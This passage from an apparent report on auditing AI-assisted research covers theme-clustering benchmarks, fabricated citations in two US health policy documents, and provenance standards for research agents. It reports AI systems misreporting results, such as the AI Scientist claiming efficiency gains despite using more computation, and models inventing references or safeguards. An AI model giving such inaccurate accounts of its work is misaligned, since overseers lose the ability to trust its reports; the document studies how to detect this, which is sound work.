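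The BERTScore result is much weaker than it sounds. *RECOM* (2026), a study of answers to Reddit questions, found that real answers scored about 0.85 to 0.87 against their references, while randomly paired texts scored 0.84. The original paper, *BERTScore* (2019), recommends subtracting such a baseline, *b*, and rescaling:

rescaled score = (raw score − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

With a baseline of 0.842, a raw score of 0.86 becomes 0.11. The right baseline depends on the texts, and it could be even higher here because the descriptions are all short academic prose and those being compared cover the same field. The scoring also paired model descriptions with human ones in whichever way gave the highest total. A fair baseline would apply the same matching to human descriptions from one review and model descriptions from another. Until somebody does this, a score above 0.8 is poor evidence that a model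 found the right themes.

### What the low scores can and cannot show

Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez conclude that citation algorithms should define the groups and language models should describe them. This advice is sensible for anyone who wants a map of citation links, but the experiment is weaker evidence that language models group papers badly.

The pipelines with ready-made groups did best partly because their descriptions came from the same groups that the ARI compared their results with. The Corpus pipelines had to recover groups based on shared references, but they received only titles and abstracts, not reference lists. Their prompt did say that the task concerned bibliographic coupling. A model that could count shared references might do much better.

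The measurement also loses a lot of information. Even a model given the correct groups scored only 0.18, so no pipeline could have scored near 1. A description of under 250 words can't mention everything in a group of 100 papers, and the themes in these fields overlap heavily. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how clearly groups separate by the content of their abstracts, had a median of 0.04 or less for every pipeline. The models could cite at most ten papers per theme, so they didn't assign most papers themselves. We don't know how well they would have done if they had sorted all the papers.

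The low human score of 0.05 is probably weak evidence about the quality of the original reviews. Their authors described groups they had made with their own software and settings from an earlier search, and rerunning a published search often returns different papers. They also wrote to explain a field to readers, not to help software assign abstracts. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez make much the same point and don't present the result as a contest between models and experts.

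It would help to know how closely the rebuilt groups matched the original groups. If the same method produces different groups when run twice on nearly the same literature, the reference used to score everyone is unstable. If the groups match closely, the low human score must come mostly from the descriptions and the way software matched papers to them.

Two human evaluators compared descriptions from five of the reviews, 25 for each pipeline. They liked the Ranked pipeline's descriptions best, and placed the human-written ones below those based on ready-made groups but above the query-only ones. This suggests that the ready-made groups produced better descriptions, though five reviews are too few to be confident.

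### Are themes found or made?

How much these scores matter depends on what a theme is supposed to be. *Clustering strategy and method selection* (2015) distinguishes "realist" aims, such as discovering groups that really exist, from "constructive" aims, such as dividing material for a practical purpose. Blood types are an example of realist groups, while postal districts are constructive and only need to help get letters delivered.

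On the realist view, a literature has a structure that a map can get wrong. A realist should want different kinds of evidence, such as shared references, direct citations and the text of the papers, to lead to the same groups. The groups should also survive small changes to the search or the settings, and specialists should recognise them. Held and Velden (2019), in *How to interpret algorithmically constructed topical structures of research specialties?*, began a test of this kind in invasion biology, the study of species that spread outside their native range. They compared a map built from links among 30,000 publications in the field with how a map of all science divides the same field, and planned to ask specialists about the topics.

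*Changing topic bias in biomedical science maps by linking documents* (2024) summarises the criticisms of citation maps and reports that expert evaluations of them are usually inconclusive. One team found that a map couldn't both keep each topic in a single group and limit each group to a single topic. Held and Velden found groups that corresponded to individual species instead of a biological field. A government looking for methods that control many invasive species could easily overlook relevant research on such a map. Citation links are therefore not a neutral standard, and a model that groups papers differently hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

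On the constructive view, a map should be judged by whether it helps its readers. An experiment could test this by having people answer questions such as "Has anyone tested this hazard in children?" using the map, an alternative map or a plain list, and comparing how many they get right. The map's makers should also say what it is for, because a division by research method suits a statistician and a division by hazard suits a regulator. People should be able to tell from the descriptions where a paper belongs. None of the experiments discussed here tested whether readers make better decisions with one map than another.

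The two views are less opposed in practice. *Onset of a conceptual outline map* (2023) points out that groups computed from data may not match meaningful categories, and that finding "true" ones always requires assumptions about how such categories would appear in the data. Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, argues that which groups count as true depends on the context and the aim, and that researchers should state which idea of truth they are using. I think an auditor can accept that and still object to a map whose conclusions change every time someone reruns it.

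People also disagree widely with each other about themes. *TaxoBench* includes a test in which two people with a background in machine learning each grouped the papers cited in ten surveys, without seeing how the surveys had grouped them.

| Comparison | ARI |
|---|---|
| One annotator with the published survey | 0.70 |
| The other annotator with the published survey | 0.23 |
| The two annotators with each other | 0.23 |
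| Models with the published survey | 0.36 |
| Models with each other | 0.46 |

An ARI far below 1 is evidently normal even for careful people. In the last row, models from several companies agree with each other more than the two people did, perhaps because the models learned from similar text. An auditor who gets the same themes from a second model therefore has weaker confirmation than one who gets them from a second person.

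Some evidence supports combining language models with an algorithm that doesn't depend on citation links. In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Taxonomy Generation for Scientific Papers via LLM-Guided Multi-Aspect Clustering*, Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested methods against 156 groupings that experts had published in computer science surveys, covering 11,600 papers. Methods that used only a language model scored an ARI of 0.01 to 0.09 against the experts, while those that also used an algorithm to group the papers by their text scored 0.09 to 0.19. None of these methods had been given the right answer, so this result supports the combination better than the six-pipeline experiment does. But the best model-only method nearly tied with the weakest combined one. The advantage may also have shrunk since then, because Zhu and colleagues built their own system on GPT-4o, and newer models working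 alone scored 0.22 to 0.35 in *TaxoBench*, though on a different set of surveys.

### Two maps of AI safety

TRecursive is an interactive map of AI safety research that language models built from about 3,200 papers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet proposed a set of categories, Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted a sample of papers into them, and the system scored the result. After a few rounds, it kept the set with the highest score, sorted all the papers, and repeated the process inside each category until it had 515 topics.

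The MIT AI Risk Repository sorts risks rather than papers. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,725 risks from 74 documents that propose general classifications of AI risk. They coded each risk by its cause and its domain, such as privacy or misinformation.

| | TRecursive | MIT AI Risk Repository |
|---|---|---|
| Finding documents | Keyword searches on AI safety subtopics, plus a web search engine | Registered protocol, published search string, reference lists, expert suggestions |
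| Origin of the categories | A language model's proposals | Two existing classifications, revised until they fitted the risks |
| Sorting | A language model | Researchers |
| Items that fit nowhere | Removed from the collection | Counted, with the main reasons |
| Independent second sorting | None reported | Not done in duplicate |

TRecursive's developer wanted to make the field easier to navigate, and published the prompts and method. The map may be good enough for browsing, but it would be a mistake to use it to judge which areas of AI safety are neglected. The papers came partly from searches on subtopics that somebody had already thought of, so the map is likely to show those subtopics again, a bias the developer acknowledges. The scoring also rewards categories of similar size, so merging a small but distinct area with a larger one can raise the score, although size counts least of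 the five criteria. A paper that doesn't fit any category disappears from the map, and papers on a new kind of risk are the most likely to fit badly.

Slattery and colleagues report much more that an auditor can check. They coded 1,480 of the risks by cause and 1,506 by domain. Of the 245 they didn't code by cause, 136 lacked the necessary information and 87 didn't meet the definition of a risk. They also mention descriptions that were too broad to code, which may account for the remaining 22. They admit that working in duplicate would have reduced errors, and that nobody has tested whether outsiders would assign risks to the same categories.

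Readers can easily read too much into a map, even one with good records. Only 3% of the documents in the repository cover the welfare of AI systems, and only 7% cover risks from AI systems interacting with each other. But Slattery and colleagues excluded documents about a single category of risk, under a rule they added after registering the protocol, so a report devoted to AI welfare would have been ineligible. The 3% therefore reflects how seldom general classifications mention the subject and doesn't measure how many people have studied it. An auditor can work this out only because the paper lists its exclusion rules and identifies those added after registration.

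Category boundaries also affect which safeguards look most popular. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) sorted 831 proposed safeguards from 13 documents into 23 subcategories. The largest was testing and auditing, with 127. The team is considering dividing it, possibly by whether a test concerns technical capabilities, compliance or effects on society. If it were split into three equal parts, each would have about 42 safeguards and rank behind data governance (57), monitoring after release (50) and disclosure of risks (44). Testing would no longer look like the most popular safeguard, even though the documents were the same. The team warns that its choice of boundaries affects the counts, and lists five other groupings it tried.

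The team had planned to rely heavily on AI assistants for this work. Partway through, it found that the assistants sometimes missed safeguards, merged several into one, or invented some that weren't in the documents. People then checked every entry against its source and reviewed every classification.

### Checks an auditor can run

The auditor can give the same papers to the same model five times, shuffling their order each time, and calculate the ARI for each of the ten pairs of runs. She can then repeat the test with a random tenth of the papers left out. This is cheap. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez spent about $500 on their whole experiment, or less than a dollar for each set of descriptions.

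She has to compare the groups themselves, not just their quality scores. *TaxoBench* ran each model three times, and the average ARI with the experts varied by only about two percentage points. But three runs can all score 0.28 against an expert and still put different papers together. If the decision depends on the claim that a theme of 12 papers is neglected, she should check how often those 12 stay together and whether other papers join them. A theme that changes between runs shouldn't support a claim about neglect, though one that stays the same can still be wrong.

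In **blind assignment**, two people get the names and descriptions of the themes and a random sample of papers, without being told where the map put each paper. They assign each paper to a theme or answer "none" or "more than one". If there are five themes of equal size and one person matches the map on 42 of 60 papers, Cohen's kappa is about 0.63.

Comparing the two people's answers is just as useful. If they disagree, the descriptions are probably too vague or the themes overlap. If they agree with each other but not with the map, the map probably has papers under the wrong themes. This can happen when a tool groups a paper by a passing mention rather than its main subject, as the tools in the Spanish plume test often did. The people should read more than the abstract of any paper that affects a decisive claim.

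Every map should come with a list of the papers that fit none of its categories. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that 16 of its 831 safeguards fitted no category. In the six-pipeline experiment, however, the software assigned every paper to the nearest description, even when the match was poor. If a map has no unassigned papers, the auditor should look for a vague theme such as "other applications" and for papers placed in themes they don't fit.

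The auditor should also count the themes that contain a single paper, because a model can avoid leaving papers ungrouped by giving each hard-to-place paper its own theme. In *TaxoBench*, GPT-5.6 Sol made about 28 categories per survey, compared with the experts' 14. Only one paper appeared in 44% of the model's categories and 17% of the experts'. Asking for more detail can make this worse. When the team told GPT-5 to build about five levels of categories, the share with one paper rose from 33% to 67%, and agreement with the experts' grouping (ARI) fell from 0.29 to 0.15. Before accepting a one-paper theme as a research gap, the auditor should search the other themes for studies of the same question.

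## Nonexistent studies in two US health policy documents

Most of the tests described so far used questions that researchers had chosen. In 2025 and 2026, outsiders checked the references in two documents that the US government had published. Both documents used research to justify health policy, and both cited studies that appear not to exist. Neither document was a systematic review.

### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

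In May 2025, a commission led by the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published the "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report on chronic illness in children. It cited more than 500 studies and other sources. A week later, the non-profit news outlet NOTUS reported in *‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Nonexistent Studies* that seven of them didn't appear to exist.

The two reporters checked the references with methods that anyone could use. The DOI given for a paper on teenagers' mental health in *JAMA Pediatrics* didn't work, and the cited issue had no article with that title. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, listed as first author, told the reporters that she had studied the subject but hadn't written that paper. A Google search for the exact title of a paper on steroids for asthma returned only the MAHA report itself. The reporters also looked for two papers on drug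 advertising in the contents pages of the cited journals and found neither.

NOTUS also found real studies that the commission had misread:

| What the commission wrote | What the cited study covered |
|---|---|
| Therapy alone works at least as well as psychiatric medicine | Antidepressants compared with each other and with placebo, but not with therapy |
| Antipsychotic prescriptions for children rose 800% from 1993 to 2009 | An eightfold rise from 1995 to 2005 |
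| Screen time affects children's sleep | College students |

The first two would have passed an existence check, and the third would have failed only because its reference named the wrong journal. The reporters found the problem with the first by contacting Joanne McKenzie, a statistician on the antidepressant review and a co-author of the PRISMA 2020 statement, but a reader who opened the paper could also have found it. Besides the wrong dates, the second has an arithmetic error, since an eightfold rise is an increase of 700%, not 800%.

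In follow-up reporting, The Washington Post counted 522 scientific footnotes in the initial version, with at least 21 dead links and several nonexistent studies, according to HealthDay (2026). The New York Times found further faulty references. The figures of 21 and seven don't conflict, because a link to a real page can stop working and a reference to an invented paper may have no link.

Seven out of 522 footnotes is only 1.3%. An auditor who checked 50 of them at random would miss all seven about half the time. For a document like this, it makes more sense to run every reference through an existence check and have a person look at the ones it flags.

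### What the corrected version replaced

The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, called the problems "formatting issues" and expressed complete confidence in Kennedy. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) didn't answer NOTUS's questions but later told reporters that it had corrected minor errors and that the substance of the report was unchanged.

On the day the story appeared, the White House published a new version with all seven references replaced. Two of the replacements were real studies by the researchers credited with the nonexistent ones, so somebody may have meant to cite those real studies. The other five were completely different works.

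Those five replacements should worry an auditor even if each one supports its sentence. Nobody can have based a claim on a source that didn't exist, and finding a new source for a sentence already written doesn't show that anyone looked for evidence against it.

HHS's quick correction nearly destroyed the evidence of the errors. A reader of a republished copy of NOTUS's article complained that the two advertising papers weren't in the MAHA report. An editor explained that HHS had been removing the false references and pointed the reader to an archived copy of the original PDF. An auditor should therefore save a copy of a document before asking its authors about it.

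### Seven articles for "body literacy"

On 23 June 2026, HHS published two funding notices for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy, one for each tier of the programme. The first, *Replicating Effective Teen Pregnancy Prevention (TPP) Programs* (2026), offered about $63 million. Grant recipients would have to teach "body literacy", by which HHS meant knowing how a healthy body works. HHS wrote that girls who receive such teaching are much more likely to remain abstinent.

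Three days later, HHS cancelled nearly all the existing grants, two years before they were due to end. Hennepin County in Minnesota, King County in Washington state, a Planned Parenthood affiliate and the sex education group SIECUS sued in July. One of their lawyers, Kate Talmor, checked the seven articles cited in the notices. She swore that two appeared to be completely made up. Three others weren't in the journals named, though articles with similar titles had appeared elsewhere.

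Judge Christopher Cooper quoted those totals in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) but didn't say which articles they referred to. The table matches the totals to the references in the first notice, based partly on descriptions in Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), an article on a little-known news site, and partly on elimination.

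| Work cited | What HHS cited it for | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Hall and others, 2012 | Many young women don't know enough to make informed decisions about sex | Nonexistent |
| Polis and Zabin, 2012 | Same | Wrongly attributed |
| Manhart and others, 2011 | Body literacy leads to healthier decisions | Wrongly attributed and doesn't support the claim: the real study concerned adults with several partners |
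| Klaus, 2004 | Body literacy makes girls more likely to remain abstinent | Nonexistent |
| Sinai and others, 2012 | Same | Wrongly attributed and doesn't support the claim: the real article reviewed family planning methods |
| O'Donnell, 2009 | How people change their lifestyles | Unchallenged |
| A seventh work, presumably only in the second notice | Unclear | Unchallenged |

"Unchallenged" means only that the plaintiffs raised no objection. It doesn't mean that anyone confirmed that the article supports the claim.

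A careful reader could have become suspicious from the notice alone. It cites Hall as pages 1 to 8 of the third 2012 issue of the *American Journal of Public Health*, but Manhart as pages 1896 to 1902 of the tenth 2011 issue. This suggests that the journal's page numbers continue from one issue to the next, so the third issue should begin in the hundreds. HHS's own note on Sinai also describes gains in knowledge and confidence but doesn't mention abstinence.

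HHS cited nothing for some of its other requirements. In their memorandum, Hennepin County (2026) and the other plaintiffs give the example of teaching boys how "repeated or artificially stimulated arousal" may affect the brain. A check of the footnotes would have missed these uncited claims.

### Why the law required proven programmes

Congress created the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program after teenage birth rates began to rise in the mid-2000s. It reserved three quarters of the grant money for a first tier of "programs that have been proven effective through rigorous evaluation". The remaining quarter pays for developing and testing new approaches, which can move to the first tier if they work.

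HHS required body literacy in both tiers, though it conceded in the notice that the United States had almost no standards for teaching it. The plaintiffs presented evidence, which HHS didn't contest, that no existing programme centred on body literacy met the other new requirements. Cooper wrote that the body literacy requirement therefore seemed irreconcilable with the law for the first tier, because there was no such programme to replicate.

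HHS told applicants to choose programmes that had been proven effective and to keep their core components. An applicant could have added lessons on body literacy to a proven programme, but the plaintiffs argued that the changed programme would no longer be the one researchers had tested.

Cooper didn't finally decide what the statute required. He based the injunction on a different test, which asks whether an agency acted in a way that was "arbitrary and capricious". An agency fails this test if it:

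- relied on factors that Congress didn't intend it to consider
- ignored an important part of the problem
- gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence before it
- made a decision too implausible to be a difference of opinion or a product of expertise

Under this test, a judge may not substitute his own judgement for the agency's, even if he thinks another policy would be better. An agency may change its position, but it has to acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it. The court considers only the reasons the agency gave when it acted, not those its lawyers think of later.

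### How much the citations counted

The false citations take up one sentence and a supporting quotation in a 61-page opinion. Cooper had many other reasons for thinking that the policy was probably unlawful:

- HHS hadn't defined vague terms such as "normalizing" sexual activity, so grant holders couldn't tell what they were allowed to teach.
- It gave no evidence for requiring abstinence education everywhere, although Congress had set aside a separate $35 million for that.
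- It apparently ignored evidence against a link between contraception and later infertility.
- It justified parental opt-outs with a Supreme Court decision about schools, although many of the programmes operate elsewhere.
- It appeared to prohibit any discussion of teenage sex in programmes meant to prevent teenage pregnancy.
- It dropped earlier practices, such as five-year grants, without acknowledging or explaining the change.

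Even the argument about body literacy didn't depend on the false citations, because HHS had itself conceded that there was little evidence to build on. The citations made HHS's evidence look worse, but Cooper would probably have blocked the policy even if all seven references had been real and relevant.

News coverage gave the nonexistent citations more weight than the judge did. According to Crosscheck's summary, he found that HHS "built its teen pregnancy policy on citations that do not exist", which is much stronger than what he wrote. HealthDay attributes the count of invented articles to Cooper, but it comes from the plaintiffs' lawyer. Crosscheck also attributes a quotation to the wrong appeals court.

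The opinion is also provisional. Cooper wrote it on a fast timetable and without the agency's full record, and the government told him that the merits couldn't be fully discussed in those circumstances. At the hearing, the government's lawyer said that not all teaching had to address abstinence or body literacy. Cooper gave this no weight because HHS had written in the notices that it required or expected both.

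### What the injunction restored

On 19 August 2026, the *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) barred HHS from implementing the new policy, including awarding money under the two notices, until a final ruling. Cooper suggested that HHS could reissue the notices under its earlier guidelines, which would let the plaintiffs compete for grants with their existing programmes.

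But he didn't restore the cancelled grants, which the journalist Moseley Morris puts at nearly $70 million. The Tucker Act requires many contract claims against the federal government to go to a separate court. Judges disagree about whether such grants count as contracts, and appeals on that question were already under way. SIECUS had no grant, so the Tucker Act probably didn't block its claim, but it hadn't shown that it would suffer the irreparable harm required for an injunction.

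The plaintiffs therefore won a pause in the policy but no immediate money. HHS hadn't appealed by 1 September, according to Crosscheck. NPR's *Congress passed $100 million for teen pregnancy prevention* (2026) reported that most of the money Congress had provided for 2026 was still unspent in late September, days before the end of the financial year.

The dispute was still going on in October. *Minn. county alleges federal administration illegally awarded teen pregnancy prevention funds* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Hennepin County's lawyers alleged that the government had illegally awarded programme funds, out of public view and with unusual haste, to a contractor with links to President Trump.

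### What is known about the use of AI

The evidence of AI use is stronger for the MAHA report. The Washington Post found that some web addresses in its references contained a marker that OpenAI's ChatGPT attaches to citations. The marker is good evidence that somebody used ChatGPT to collect at least some of the sources, but it doesn't show who did or whether ChatGPT also wrote any of the text. Leavitt declined to say whether the commission had used AI.

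In the GhostCite tests, models fabricated between 14% and 95% of the references they wrote from memory. At those rates, seven nonexistent papers would suggest that a model wrote roughly seven to 50 of the 522 references from memory. This estimate is crude, because the tests covered computer science and someone may have removed other false references before publication.

The only evidence of AI use in the funding notices is the pattern of errors. Cooper called such citations "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", which is an inference, not a finding that HHS used AI. The opinion mentions no leftover marker, admission or denial, and HHS didn't answer the Post's request for comment about the ruling. A careless person can easily cite the wrong journal for a real article, but is less likely to invent a whole article by accident. Someone could also have copied the references from another unreliable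 document.

An auditor can reject a false reference without knowing whether a model generated it. But knowing would help her decide what else to check, because if a model generated the references, it may also have generated the sentences they were meant to support.

### Journalists and courts as auditors

| | MAHA report | Funding notices |
|---|---|---|
| Who checked | News reporters | A lawyer for the plaintiffs |
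| What they used | The published PDF, journal contents pages, Google and emails to the supposed authors | The published notices and the journals |
| Time from release to the first public check | About a week | 22 days |
| What happened next | New references the same day, with the substance unchanged | An injunction 57 days after release, mostly for other reasons |

Both checks relied on public documents, so they could show that references were false but not how they got into the text. A lawsuit may eventually reveal more, because a court's full review of an agency's decision normally covers the whole administrative record. Reporters can ask for drafts and search logs, but officials can refuse to comment, as Leavitt did about AI.

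Courts can review such documents only in some cases. The plaintiffs could sue because they had lost grants, or the income and work that depended on them, and because the notices set binding conditions for new grants. The MAHA report awarded no money and imposed no duties, so a similar lawsuit against it would probably have failed. Journalists and other unofficial readers may be the only outside auditors of a report like that.

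Corrections also work differently in the two settings. The White House could replace five references with unrelated ones without changing the substance of the report. HHS couldn't have defended its notices in court by replacing references, because judges disregard reasons that an agency supplies after its decision. It would have had to issue a new policy with better reasons.

Speed mattered in the second case because applications were due on 23 July, and the plaintiffs filed their criticism of the citations only eight days earlier. By then, applicants had spent most of the 30-day window designing programmes around a requirement with almost no valid evidence behind it.

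The lawsuit did uncover evidence that HHS had left out, which a citation check can't do. The plaintiffs had a strong incentive to look for research against the policy, and they submitted statements about the poor results of abstinence-only education and the safety of contraception. Some of this came from an employee of SIECUS, which campaigns for sex education, so an auditor should check it as carefully as HHS's footnotes. HHS hadn't contested it when Cooper ruled.

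## Proposals for audit trails that link each claim to its evidence

A record of how officials wrote the two health documents might have shown where the false references came from. Several groups proposed such records in 2026, partly because the logs that many AI agents already keep are a poor basis for an audit.

### Why a log of actions is not enough

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) distinguishes visibility from auditability. An agent's log lists, in order, its searches, the pages it opened, the code it ran and the text it wrote. If a report says that a vaccine's side effects are rare in teenagers, the log may show that the agent opened 140 pages before writing that sentence, but not which of them, if any, supports it.

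*Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reports a gain of 4.2 percentage points when its experiment produced a smaller gain or none. In an ordinary log, the claim is somewhere in the model's output and the evidence is in a file referenced in another entry. If the system keeps a record of each claim with its evidence and the result of a check, a reviewer can go straight to the claims that failed.

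*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case. The AI Scientist, a system that runs machine learning experiments and writes papers about them, was supposed to reduce the computation needed to train a model. Its method raised accuracy but used 23% more computation, and its paper still claimed improved training efficiency. Outside evaluators spent hours reading code and logs to work out what had happened.

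Rasheed and colleagues correctly object that logs can't explain why the agent interpreted its results that way. But an auditor can reject the claim without that explanation, because the measured costs contradict it. A link from the claim to those measurements would have let an auditor find the error in minutes.

### What W3C PROV records and leaves out

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published a general format for provenance records, *PROV-DM*, in 2013. The format has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a web page or an idea. An activity happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for what happened.

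PROV's seven core relations connect entities, activities and agents. For example, a PROV record can show that a language model acted on behalf of a review team, that the model's summarising step used a trial report and generated a sentence, and that the sentence was derived from the report.

None of the seven relations means "supports" or "contradicts". A PROV record linking a sentence to a trial is the same, and still accurate, whether the sentence reports the result correctly or claims a large benefit when the trial found none. The standard also leaves it to whoever makes the record to decide when one thing "was derived from" another. Using something in an activity doesn't prove that it influenced the result. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes paint that never reaches the canvas.

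But PROV allows extensions, and its entities can include ideas, so a claim can be an entity too. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (2026) combines PROV records with a graph of claims, assumptions and evidence. An auditor can then look up which evidence supports a claim, which model version drafted the claim and who approved it.

### The Auditable Autonomous Research standard

Rasheed and colleagues proposed the Auditable Autonomous Research (AAR) standard in February 2026. They call a research agent auditable if independent reviewers can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to generate them, using only the report, its provenance graph and the cited sources. An agent fails if reviewers have to rerun experiments or reconstruct its reasoning from logs.

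The provenance graph has three kinds of node:

- a source, with its DOI or web address, an excerpt and the time
- a reasoning step, with the inference, its type (deduction, induction or synthesis) and the model that made it
- a claim, with its wording and its place in the report

Each link between nodes has a type: supports, contradicts, refines or prerequisite. A "supports" link also has a strength, *v*, from 0 to 1. A reader who follows the links back from a claim gets its provenance path. The standard uses four measures:

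| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Claims with a complete path to their sources ÷ all claims |
| Provenance soundness | Claim–source citations with *v* above a threshold ÷ all such citations |
| Contradiction transparency | Conflicts between sources that the report discloses ÷ all conflicts between its sources |
| Audit effort | Average minutes an expert needs to verify a claim, over a sample |

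The threshold for soundness depends on the field. To estimate audit effort, Rasheed and colleagues suggest counting the steps and sources in a claim's path as an easier alternative to timing experts.

Soundness is nearly the same as DeepTRACE's citation accuracy, and it too can penalise a sentence that correctly combines several studies. Contradiction transparency is more unusual and harder to calculate, because someone first has to find every conflict among the sources, including those the report doesn't mention, and decide whether two trials with different patients really conflict.

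The definition of auditability also needs adjusting. Rasheed and colleagues write that an agent can produce a report in minutes, so a careful human check will almost never take less effort than generating it. In their conclusion, they compare checking a report with redoing the work, which is a more useful standard.

The paper presents the standard as a perspective and illustrates it with one invented example, which is inconsistent. A caption explains the example's soundness of 0.25 as one valid citation out of four, while the main text explains it as one claim out of four with a complete path. The second explanation describes coverage, and the example has only three claims. Both conflicts in the example are between a source and a claim, although the formula counts only conflicts between sources. Developers will have to settle these definitions before anyone can compare their scores.

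A numerical claim also needs more than a link to a passage. *Quantitative Evidence Mining for Plausibility-Aware Biomedical AI* (Babaiha, Geissler and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording what was measured, the value and unit, the comparison, the population, the conditions, the timing and the uncertainty. For the main e-cigarette result, the record would include the risk ratio, its interval, the number of participants and the comparison with nicotine replacement. An auditor could then see at once that the figure doesn't apply to e-cigarettes compared with no treatment.

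### A worked example with 200 claims

Suppose a report on a drug's safety contains 200 claims, and 180 of them link to a passage in a source. Its coverage is 180/200 = 0.90. An auditor checks a random sample of 60 linked claims, each with one citation, and finds that the cited passage supports the claim in 48 cases. The estimated soundness is 48/60 = 0.80. About 0.90 × 0.80 = 72% of the report's claims, or 144, are linked to a passage that supports them.

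That leaves about 36 claims with a link that doesn't support them and 20 with no link. Some of those 56 may be true, but a reader has no good way to confirm them from the report.

The sample gives a 95% interval for soundness of about 70% to 87%, which corresponds to roughly 63% to 79% of all 200 claims being traceable and supported. To narrow the soundness interval to plus or minus five percentage points, the auditor would have to check about 104 linked claims.

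If each check takes ten minutes, the sample of 60 takes 10 hours, a sample of 104 takes about 17, and all 180 linked claims take 30. Rasheed and colleagues say software can check a provenance graph in milliseconds per claim. This is plausible for checking whether a link exists, but a person or program still has to read the passage to judge whether it supports the claim.

A random sample is a poor way to check decisive claims. Suppose eight of the linked claims are decisive, for example because a regulator would withdraw the drug if one of them were false. Each has a one-in-three chance of being in the sample of 60. If the decisive claims are as reliable as the rest and their errors are independent, the chance that all eight are supported is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. Checking all eight takes 80 minutes, so the auditor should check them first and use the random sample to judge the rest of the report.

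### The AI Research Object

A research object packages a study's text with its data, code and methods. RO-Crate is a common format for such packages, with a machine-readable file that describes each item and how the items relate. In *Inspectable AI for Science* (April 2026), Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues used RO-Crate to package the records of AI-assisted writing as an "AI Research Object".

In a demonstration of one proposal, Llama 3.1, a small open model, drafted the related-work section of a paper. A person first reads each source paper and writes structured notes on its findings, strengths and limitations. The model sorts the papers into groups and drafts the section using only those notes. It has to mark any claim the notes don't support as needing a human check, and finish with a list of claims and the papers that support them. A person then verifies the draft.

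The package includes the notes, prompt templates, draft, claim list and a one-page card with the model's name and settings. It also contains a hash of each prompt and response. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and almost any change to the text produces a different code. A reader who later receives the full prompts and responses can use the hashes to confirm that they match the originals.

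Binkyte and colleagues released one sample run to show that the method is feasible. They didn't measure the quality of the writing or test whether reviewers found the package useful. The trail links the draft to a person's notes and the identity of each paper, but not to specific passages in those papers, so a claim can match the notes and still be wrong if the person misread the paper.

### Sealed versions, hashed numbers and separate reviewers

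*Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing* (Zhou and Yu, August 2026) describes a stricter workflow. Every change goes into git, a system that stores successive versions of files. At important points, the team seals the work by listing a hash for every protocol, source and script, and must log any later change as an amendment. Scripts insert reported numbers from hashed sources, so nobody types them by hand. Automated checks can block a document, and the team records every failure and override.

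A model is not allowed to approve its own work. Models from other companies review it in a separate workspace that contains only the files they need.

Zhou and Yu tested the workflow on their own study of how provincial science funding guidelines changed, and looked back at an earlier conference talk. The funding study included a test with a stopping rule written in advance. The result triggered the rule, and the team withdrew the claim the test was meant to support. This is good evidence that the team kept to the sealed rule when the result was inconvenient, but it is a single case.

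The claim records were much less reassuring:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Sentences that software identified as likely claims and that had an entry in the claim register | 151 of 398 |
| Registered claims with at least one piece of evidence attached | 167 of 167 |
| Sampled claims with sufficient evidence | 10 of 30 |

An auditor who saw only the second row would think the trail was complete. The first row shows why someone other than the authors should decide what counts as a claim, because authors could reach 100% coverage by registering only the claims they had linked. The third row shows that a link alone proves little. With a sample of 30, the true share of registered claims with sufficient evidence could be between about 20% and 50%.

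Of the hashed sources, 106 passed their checks, six were pending and none failed. A hash check can show that a source file hasn't changed, but not whether the file supports the claim it's cited for.

Zhou and Yu are unusually open about these weaknesses. They built the workflow, ran the projects and measured the results themselves, without a comparison group. They call their observations provisional and don't claim that the workflow improved the research. They also describe withdrawing a set of claims prepared for human judges. The set had passed every automated check, but it contained unfilled placeholders where the judges needed quotations to assess the claims.

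### How well models can do the auditing

Thirty hours of checking is too much for most readers, so developers want models to do some of it. The best results come from *DiscoveryAgent*, in which Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) built a research agent that saves each step with its question, report and code. They took 50 claims from the agent's work on classifying stars, altered 25 to make the results look better, and had GPT-5.6 Sol look for the altered ones. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.965 with the full records and 0.268 with the report alone.

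A model that flagged all 50 claims would have scored 0.667, so the auditor, which scored 0.268, probably flagged very few. Without the records, it had little to compare the claims with.

The arrangement of the records also affected how many errors the auditor caught. The same auditor did worse with the records of two other systems. In one, the true value of an inflated figure was in a separate file that a summary referred to, and only three of six audits caught the inflation. In the other, all three audits missed the removal of a warning because the evidence supporting the warning was scattered across several experiments.

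These errors contradicted the agent's own records, which makes them easier to find than a misreading of a study. If the agent had recorded a wrong number, the report could match the record perfectly and still be wrong. The developers also tested their own system.

Queen and colleagues then gave eight people an hour to find planted errors in a paper. Four had the paper and code, and found an average of 0.25 errors each. The other four also had the saved records and an audit agent, and found an average of 3.5. The gap is large, even for such small groups, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the audit agent from that of the records.

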